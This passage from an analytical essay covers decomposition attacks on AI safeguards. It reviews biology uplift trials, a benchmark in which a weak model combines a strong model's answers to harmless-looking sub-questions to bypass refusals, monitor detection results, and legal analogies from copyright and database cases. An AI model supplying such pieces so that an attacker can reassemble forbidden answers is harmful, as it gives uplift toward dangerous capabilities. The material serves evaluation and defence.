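The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either only the internet (76) or the internet and AI models (77). Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The five tasks were harmless, but together they stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks.

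Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio between the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

The separate tasks give a different impression. The table shows what happens when an evaluator combines the results for the three core tasks in different ways:

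| | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core task A | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Core task B | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 |
| Core task C | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 |
| Average of the three | 28.5% | 34.2% | 1.20 |
| Product of the three | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.62 |
| People who completed all three | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The same people doing the same tasks appear to gain 20%, gain 62% or lose 21%, depending on how the evaluator combines the parts. The choice of method can therefore change the apparent direction of a result. None of these differences is statistically significant, so the table does not show that models helped with the pieces and hurt the whole.

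Multiplying the success rates for the three tasks also gives far too low an estimate. If success at each task had been independent of success at the others, about 1% or 2% of people would have completed all three, but 5% to 7% did. One reason is that people could attempt task C only after succeeding at task A. Ability also seems to have mattered, since the statistical models that best fitted the data allowed for some participants being better than others at every task.

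Hong and colleagues had expected models to make a much larger difference. Based on pilot work, they assumed that average success on the core tasks would rise from 51% to 69%, a factor of 1.35. Allowing for some overlap between the people who succeed at different tasks, they calculated that completion would more than double, from 18.8% to 40.4%. As in the four-step example, modest gains on each task multiply into a large overall gain. They chose the number of participants to detect a difference of that size, but completion was so rare that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

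The researchers pooled all five tasks after the fact and estimated that models make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of people with models than without got that far. Active Site, which ran the trial, reports the same pattern at 16 of 17 steps in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, and calls the trend positive.

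This progress could mean that people with models were ahead of the others and would have finished more often with a few more weeks. It could also mean that they reached a bottleneck sooner and then got stuck there with everyone else. Task A supports the first, more worrying interpretation, since people with models succeeded at it about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 participants who attended regularly, 80% of those with models completed it, against 63% of those without. Task B supports the second interpretation, since people with models fell behind only at its last step.

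### Three days at Los Alamos

Of the three studies, only *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, December 2025) required people to use their own results from one stage in the next. This smaller study recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1. The harmless procedure took three days, and participants had to complete each day's work before starting the next. They got two attempts.

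On the first attempt, one of the five people without the model and three of the five with it got through all three days. After the second attempt, the totals rose to three without the model and four with it. But tests confirmed the final product for only two people without the model and three with it, so one person in each group had passed every stage without making a detectable product. An evaluator who relied on the stage results would have counted both as successes.

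With five people in a group, a difference of one person is no evidence of uplift. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised completion in both groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the study a pilot and describe its results only as consistent with uplift.

### Where the difference comes from

The computer study tested pieces and found a gain of about three and a half times, while the laboratory trial found no gain on the whole. But the trial also tested pieces, and its estimated gain on a typical separate task was only 1.4 times. Most of the gap between the studies therefore appears even when both test pieces, so it can't be attributed to the trial's testing the whole.

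Part of the gap comes from using ratios. In the computer study, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points from a very low start. At core task A in the laboratory, success rose by nearly 14 points, but from 55%, so the ratio was only 1.25. Using ratios does not explain the results on the three hardest laboratory tasks, though. Fewer than 20% of people succeeded at each of them without models, and the changes ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 6.

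The models cannot explain much of it either. Participants in both February studies used the leading models of mid-2025, and safeguards made little difference. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, and in the computer study, about 90% of the participants with models gave no sign of trouble with safeguards.

Differences between the participants may have contributed. Some people in the computer study had experience testing or prompting language models, while most of those in the laboratory were undergraduates who received four hours of training. But neither group got the full benefit of the models. In the computer study, the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. In the laboratory, people who used the models more were not clearly more likely to succeed at task A.

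The format of the tasks probably matters more. A novice facing a multiple-choice question can ask a model for the answer and submit it, and four out of five participants with models did ask for direct answers. To that extent, the study measured how much of the model's own score remains when a person submits its answers. In a laboratory, the person also has to carry out the advice. Participants in both groups of the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests they needed to see how to do things.

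*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, makes the trial less convincing as proof that the need for hands-on skill protects against misuse by novices. Many readers had taken it that way. The reanalysis uses the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models to examine core task B, which begins with choices that a person can make on paper. In the original records, 56 of the 77 people with models had made one of these choices correctly, but only 12 completed the task, so most failures seemed to happen at the bench.

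The records were too generous. Many people had requested several options, of which only some were right, and then used the wrong ones. When the researchers counted what people actually used in their last attempt, the numbers were:

| People with models, core task B | Number |
|---|---|
| In the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Made the main choice correctly | 33 |
| Also chose the right method | 29 |
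| Completed the task | 12 |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and then failed, 31 had made a wrong choice on paper, and the models had often given them wrong advice. The other 17 failed after choosing correctly. The success rate for the practical work could therefore be as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%, instead of the 21% that the original records implied. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 31 might have failed at the bench even if they had chosen correctly.

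This is the bottleneck from the four-step example, and here better models can remove it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions better. If all 60 people had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have completed task B, twice as many as did. That figure is probably too high, because the people who chose well may also have been better at practical work. Still, the trial's result is not a reliable estimate of what a novice could do with late-2026 models.

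The reanalysis also shows that step scores depend on how an evaluator defines a step. "Requested the right materials" and "used the right materials" sound almost the same, but 56 people passed under one definition and 33 under the other.

The three studies offer only weak evidence about the effect of combining parts. The kind of task and the quality of the models' advice explain more of the difference between their results than combining parts does. Neither the long computer task nor the laboratory trial found a gain on the whole task, but both were too small to rule one out.

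### Questions that only a combination can answer

Trials like these take months, while an evaluator can put a set of questions to every new model. Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, which Brown and colleagues built in 2025, is an attempt to measure combined help in this cheaper way. It measures misuse uplift, meaning what an attacker gains from a particular model beyond his own knowledge and tools. A question is a valid test of this only if it meets three conditions:

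1. *A weak model without safeguards gets it wrong.* Otherwise the attacker has no need of the stronger model.
2. *A strong model with safeguards refuses it.* Otherwise he can simply ask.
3. *A strong model without safeguards can answer it.* Otherwise there is no help to be had.

Existing benchmarks fail these conditions. A small open model could already solve more than 90% of the tasks in HarmBench, a standard test of whether models refuse harmful requests, so helping with them gives an attacker almost nothing. WMDP, an older set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, fails because safety-trained models rarely refuse its questions. Its designers avoided dangerous questions and asked instead about the "precursors, neighbors, and components of real-world hazardous information". When Brown and colleagues put these questions to Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7, both with strong safety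 training, the models answered more than 99.9% of them.

The developers had no reason to train the models to refuse such questions, which students and researchers also ask, so that result does not mean safety training failed. It shows that a benchmark made of components cannot test whether safeguards work, because the model is supposed to answer. Such a benchmark also cannot measure uplift by itself, since knowing many components of a task is not the same as being able to complete it.

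To find questions that meet all three conditions, Brown and colleagues had a model write harder and plainly forbidden versions of the WMDP questions, then discarded every question that failed a condition. In biology, 50 of about 4,800 candidates remained. They took an answer as correct if several strong models without safeguards agreed on it, so they would miss a mistake that all those models shared.

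The small attacker model did little better than guessing on these questions by itself. When it had a strong model's answers to harmless-looking pieces, it got between 46% and 81% of the questions right, depending on the strong model. The gain disappeared on the original WMDP questions, where combining pieces worked less well than asking the strong model directly. This suggests that splitting a question loses some information and helps only when asking directly is blocked. Giving a monitor a user's most suspicious earlier requests along with the latest one raised its detection AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 with a small model and from 0.71 to 0.86 with a larger one.

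This is a better test than a list of components, because answering correctly requires putting the pieces together. But the whole it tests is a multiple-choice question, which is itself only a small part of any real task. A question also stops being valid once a freely available model can answer it, much as capability gains expire on Anthropic's severity scale.

### Testing the steps and the whole

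Even if finishing is what matters, testing only whether people finish is hard, as the laboratory trial shows. Suppose 6.6% of people complete a task without a model and an evaluator wants a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. By the usual formula, she needs about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. She would also learn nothing about why the others failed.

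Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing the task into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the one before. Everyone then provides evidence about every segment, and the evaluator can see where a model helps. But each person starts each segment with sound materials, while outside a study a mistake made on the first day may ruin the work done on the third. Hong and colleagues accept a similar limitation, because their participants never had to join the tasks into one continuous procedure.

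An evaluator could combine the two methods by testing segments with most participants and having a smaller group do the whole task. If the smaller group finishes much less often than the segment results predict, the difference measures how hard it is to put the pieces together. If a model narrows that difference, it helps people combine the pieces, which no score for a single segment would show.

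She should also report the weakest segment separately, with and without the model, because the chance of finishing the whole task cannot exceed the chance of completing that segment. Developers could then track performance on that segment as new models come out and repeat the human trial when it improves. Romero-Severson and colleagues propose a similar plan, in which large human studies identify where uplift occurs and cheaper benchmarks then track those points. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by one of the researchers on the laboratory trial, suggests running such trials every six months and says the main obstacle is finding people to run them, not money.

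Even a well-run trial gives only a rough idea of the danger. According to GovAI, nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects. Participants in the laboratory trial did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which made their job easier than an attacker's. But they could work only during fixed sessions and had to stop after eight weeks, limits that a determined attacker would not face.

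Risk may also increase by less than success on the tested tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey of subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They had expected 27% of the people with models to complete the core tasks, about five times the actual rate. They predicted that the chance of a human-caused outbreak would only double if a future trial showed that models made novices five times as successful. That would make sense if the trial's tasks are only some of the steps an attacker has to complete.

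One of the missing steps is planning the attack. In all three studies, the researchers had already chosen the tasks and told participants what to aim for. In a decomposition attack, the attacker has to work out the plan or get it from a model. When evaluators give every participant the plan, the control group receives help that the model might have supplied. To measure that help, evaluators would have to give some participants only the final goal and score planning as a separate step.

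## What copyright's rules on many small takings can and cannot teach

Most of the copyright cases described earlier compare one work with another. The closest legal parallels to a decomposition attack are a few cases, in copyright and a neighbouring area of law, in which someone took very little at a time but did so many times.

### 643 questions about one television series

The Second Circuit's *Castle Rock Entertainment, Inc. v. Carol Publishing Group, Inc.* (1998) concerned *The Seinfeld Aptitude Test*, a book of 643 trivia questions about the television comedy *Seinfeld*. Its author, Beth Golub, drew on 84 of the 86 episodes that had aired by then, averaging about eight questions per episode. No episode supplied more than 20 questions, and those 20 quoted 3.6% of the episode by one side's count and 5.6% by the other's.

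American courts excuse copying that is too trivial to matter. Each episode had its own copyright, and the defendants pointed out that the Copyright Act refers to a copyrighted "work" in the singular. If the judges had considered each episode separately, the copying would have looked much smaller. They accepted that the Act's wording supported this approach, but found that earlier rulings tended to favour adding the fragments up. They treated the series as a single work because the book was about the whole series. They said the defendants would have had a stronger case if Golub had taken a few fragments from each of 84 unrelated programmes.

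Setting aside unprotected material did not help the defendants. Golub asked about things the writers had invented, such as Kramer enjoying airports because the baggage carousels hypnotise him. She did not ask about true facts, such as the names of the actors.

The defendants also argued that a quiz has no plot or pace, so it could not resemble a comedy under the "total concept and feel" test. The judges found that test unhelpful for comparing works of such different kinds. They held that a copy can infringe even if nobody could recreate the original from it. They upheld an award of $403,000 and a permanent ban on the book.

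Samuelson observes that the judges found infringement even though none of the several tests they discussed would have led to that finding. The opinion is therefore a better example of how to choose what to add up than of how to judge the total.

### Eleven words at a time

In *Infopaq International A/S v Danske Dagblades Forening* (2009), the European Court of Justice considered much smaller pieces. This court, now usually called the CJEU, later decided *Mio/konektra*. Infopaq, a Danish media-monitoring company, scanned newspaper articles and searched them for words its customers had chosen. The software stored each match with the five words before it and the five after it, and Infopaq printed the eleven-word extract. An association of newspaper publishers objected that Infopaq needed permission.

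The judges held that anyone may use single words, and that a writer creates something original only through "the choice, sequence and combination of those words". Copying eleven words can therefore infringe copyright if they express the writer's own creation. The judges left the Danish courts to decide whether these extracts did.

The court added that Infopaq often took many extracts from the same article, and that the "cumulative effect" might be to rebuild long passages. If the sixth and thirteenth words of an article are both search words, one extract covers words 1 to 11 and the other covers words 8 to 18, so together they reproduce the first eighteen words. But the court's formal answer concerns a single extract. The remark about cumulative effect helps explain why infringement was likely, but does not create a separate rule for adding up extracts. Fredenslund (2013), in *Denmark*, reports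 that the Danish Supreme Court ruled against Infopaq eight years after the dispute began.

### Repeated takings from a database

European law also has a rule specifically for repeated small takings, but it belongs to a database right that is separate from copyright. EUR-Lex's *Legal protection* explains that a database can have copyright protection for the creative selection and arrangement of its contents, and protection under the database right for a substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting them. The database right does not require the creativity that was missing in *Feist*.

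Someone with lawful access to a database may normally take insubstantial parts of it. But Article 7(5) of the European Union's *Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection of databases* (1996) forbids "repeated and systematic" taking of insubstantial parts if this conflicts with normal exploitation of the database or unreasonably harms its maker's legitimate interests. This is the closest of these rules to the problem of decomposition, because each taking could be lawful by itself. In *Castle Rock*, by contrast, each fragment already contained protected expression.

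The court narrowed Article 7(5) considerably in *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004). The Board, which organised British racing, kept a large database of races and thoroughbred horses. The bookmaker William Hill displayed details of races on its betting site, which it took from newspapers and from a subscription service that got its information from the Board.

Repeated takings break the rule only if their cumulative effect is to rebuild the whole database or a substantial part of it, or to make that much available to the public, according to the European Court of Justice's press release *Neither the obtaining, verification nor presentation of the contents of a football* (2004), which does not bind the court. William Hill repeatedly and systematically took data for every race, but the judges saw "no possibility" that these takings would add up to a substantial part, so the Board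 lost on this point.

A part can be substantial in quantity or in quality. For quantity, a court compares the amount taken with the whole database, and William Hill had used only a tiny part. For quality, the court considers how much the maker invested in obtaining, checking or presenting the material taken. The Board had itself created the race times and lists of runners, and the judges held that investment in creating data does not count.

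In *Database rights*, the law firm CMS criticised this reading of "repeated and systematic" as "very odd" because William Hill was taking the data with the most commercial value. The criticism also matters for AI misuse, because a rule that applies only once the pieces rebuild something large can miss a small piece that causes most of the harm.

In *Innoweb v. Wegener* (2013), the same court considered small takings by many people. Innoweb ran GasPedaal, a site that passed its visitors' searches on to other sites, including Wegener's AutoTrack. GasPedaal ran about 100,000 searches of AutoTrack a day, according to SCL's *Database Right*. Each search displayed only a very small part of AutoTrack's collection. But the court held that the operator of such a search engine can, under certain conditions, be re-using all or a substantial part of the database, Out-Law News reports. The operator could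 therefore be liable even if no visitor saw more than a few entries.

### What carries over to AI misuse

None of these judges was considering AI misuse, so the lessons drawn here are inferences from their reasoning.

A provider should choose its unit of judgement openly. In *Castle Rock*, the judges named both possible units, explained their choice and acknowledged the argument against it. A provider could similarly publish whether it adds up requests within a conversation, an account or an organisation, and over how many days. A user who was warned would then know which of her requests had counted, and could object that some belonged to different projects.

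*Castle Rock* also supports adding up requests only when they belong to the same piece of work. The pupil who asks the tutoring service sixty questions about many assignments resembles a quiz writer who draws on 84 unrelated programmes. The cheat's seven questions all concern one essay, as Golub's 643 all concerned one series. The judges had an easier job, though, because a television series has an obvious boundary, while the service has to work out which questions belong together.

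The best unit for judging harm depends on the decision. A provider deciding whether to warn a customer needs to know what that customer's requests add up to, as in the William Hill case. Whether a model is safe to release depends on what it makes available to everybody, as in *Innoweb*, and the provider can assess that with an uplift evaluation, without anyone's account history.

After choosing a unit, the provider should ask what the pieces jointly rebuild. Volume alone then doesn't count as evidence, since sixty questions about spelling and dates do not produce a graded essay, however high their total score. The rulings differ on how complete the result must be. *Castle Rock* does not require that anyone could recreate the original, while the William Hill ruling requires the pieces to rebuild at least a substantial part of it. The William Hill standard seems better for most misuse, because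 an attacker usually needs something that works. But the provider should measure "substantial" by how much the pieces help, because six easy pieces out of seven may help an attacker less than the one they could not get elsewhere.

The provider should also disregard material that is free for anyone to use, but still consider how someone has arranged it. *Infopaq* gives the simplest example, since copyright can protect a newspaper article even though it doesn't protect the individual words. The same reasoning applies to public facts that a model has selected and ordered.

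Unlike copyright, which gives no credit for labour alone, the database right counts the effort of finding existing material and collecting it in one place. A model can save an attacker the same kind of effort by gathering scattered public information, so the database right is a closer analogy for uplift in this respect. But an uplift evaluator should also count new material that the model creates, whereas the court in the William Hill case excluded investment in creating material.

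Golub and her publisher also tried the American defence of fair use. The Second Circuit considered both what their book had done to the market and what would happen to it if conduct like theirs became widespread. AI companies could likewise consider the effect of several of their models all giving the same dangerous answer. This would reveal the help the models give together, even if no single model adds anything to the others.

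### A limit on each answer can fail in total

For one of these lessons there is also a mathematical proof, from research on whether AI models copy their training data. Three computer scientists, Vyas, Kakade and Barak, had proposed a safeguard called near access-freeness. It compares a model with a "safe" model that never had access to a particular copyrighted work *c*. For every prompt *x*, the two must satisfy

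*P*_model(similar to *c* | *x*) ≤ 2^*k* × *P*_safe(similar to *c* | *x*)

For example, if *k* is 1, the model is at most twice as likely as the safe model to produce something substantially similar to the work. If the safe model would do so once in a billion attempts, the first model would do so at most twice in a billion.

This limit applies to one prompt at a time. Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that it may give no protection against a user who sends many prompts. Cohen constructs a model that meets the limit for any *k* above zero but still lets a user recover the entire training data word for word with a probability above 99%. Each answer can leak up to *k* bits of the data. With *k* at 0.1, a passage of 8,000 bits (about a thousand characters) would take at least 80,000 answers, which a user could easily collect with a program.

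Cohen designed this model to fail, and accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in many natural settings. But the proof shows that answers can be unsafe together even when each one meets a strict limit. Glukhov and colleagues found the same weakness in their own limit on leakage, which grows with the number of questions.

Cohen's solution is to judge the work the user finally produces, however many prompts went into it. It compares the user's chance of copying with the chance in a "clean room", where the same user works with a model trained without the copyrighted work or anything derived from it. A training method passes if every user whose chance of copying in the clean room is at most β has a chance of at most κ with the real model. The clean room serves the same purpose as the baseline in an uplift study.

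This solution is harder to apply to misuse than the proof is. Cohen's guarantee protects "blameless" users from copying by accident, and Cohen notes that malicious users can always get a model to copy. A decomposition attacker intends the result, so a guarantee for careful users does not cover him.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Courts have several advantages that AI providers lack. We again infer which position each difference supports, here from the rulings and from the evidence on AI systems in earlier sections.

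A court has a fixed work to protect. The judges in *Castle Rock* could compare the quiz with one series, and the European judges could compare William Hill's data with one database. A provider has to guard against an open-ended set of harms, so it often can't say what the pieces would be a substantial part of. This is the biggest problem for measuring each piece, because nobody can calculate how much an answer helps with an unspecified task. It favours judging the whole record with a model that can recognise harms nobody listed, as happened with the ingredients for explosives in Anthropic's account summaries. On a narrow subject such as chemical weapons, the provider can list most of the harms, and rules for single requests become more practical.

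The judges in *Castle Rock* also had both works in front of them, and Golub admitted how she had made hers. A provider may hold only part of the record, and cannot tell from requests alone whether two unconnected accounts are sharing answers. The European Court of Justice held that taking data indirectly counts too, so it did not matter that William Hill had used newspapers instead of the Board's own database. But a provider cannot trace an answer that one user passes to another. Gaps in the record favour piecewise judgement, which needs only the request or answer at hand. They weaken whole-record judgement, because the missing material might have completed an attack or cleared an innocent user.

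In copyright cases, the defendant usually publishes the assembled pieces. Golub's publisher sold her book, and William Hill put its race data on a website. *Infopaq* is a partial exception, because the company printed its extracts for its own summary writers, but the publishers found out about the scanning and the court received a full description of the process. An attacker, however, combines a model's answers where the provider can't see the result. A court could compare the pupil's essay with the tutoring service's answers, but the service has only the answers, which are the same for the cheat and the conscientious pupil. This is a reason to measure how much the answers would help anyone who received them, which doesn't require guessing what a particular pupil did next. It is also a reason not to ban someone based only on the record of answers.

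Courts can take years to decide a case. Castle Rock complained about the quiz book in November 1994, and the appeal ended in July 1998. A classifier that blocks answers has seconds at most, so it cannot consult experts or hear the user's side. A court can also undo some of the harm afterwards, as when the trial judge in *Castle Rock* ordered the defendants to destroy their copies of the book, but a provider cannot take back an answer that someone has already read. The shortage of time favours piecewise judgement for blocking, ideally with enough of the conversation in view to understand the answer. Time is much less of a constraint in later review, where staff can take days and whole-record judgement has more to offer.

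Wrong decisions also have different consequences in the two fields. Castle Rock won $403,000 even though *Seinfeld*'s audience had grown after the book came out and there was no evidence that the book had made the series less profitable. If the court had wrongly ruled for Golub, the company would have lost some money and some control over its programme. A missed attack with a biological weapon could kill people, which no later payment would put right. But a provider also judges far more cases than a court does, and nearly all of them are innocent.

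A simple formula shows how these costs affect the decision. Suppose *F* is the cost of acting against an innocent user and *M* is the cost of failing to act against an attacker. Acting does more good than harm on average if the probability *p* that the user is an attacker satisfies

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which matches the usual standard in civil cases, where a claim must be more likely true than not. If missing an attacker is 99 times as bad as the other error, the threshold falls to 1%. Even a 1% threshold would not justify blocking every conversation that the Oxford intent monitor flagged at a 10% false-positive rate. With 1,000 harmful conversations for every million harmless ones, slightly under 1% of its flags would be correct.

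A high enough value for *M* would justify blocking almost everyone. In that example, the monitor would leave about 900,000 harmless conversations and 44 harmful ones unflagged. If a missed attack were more than about 20,000 times as bad as a mistaken block, the formula would justify blocking those conversations too. This supports a wide safety margin on the few subjects that could lead to harm on the scale of a biological weapon, but the same margin applied to everything a model does would make the model useless.

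The provider can also choose a response with a lower *F*, such as having a pupil explain her essay to a teacher instead of closing her account. If that conversation harms an innocent pupil a hundredth as much as a ban would, much weaker evidence is enough to justify it. This helps whole-record judgement, because flags that are often too unreliable for a ban may still be reliable enough for a conversation.
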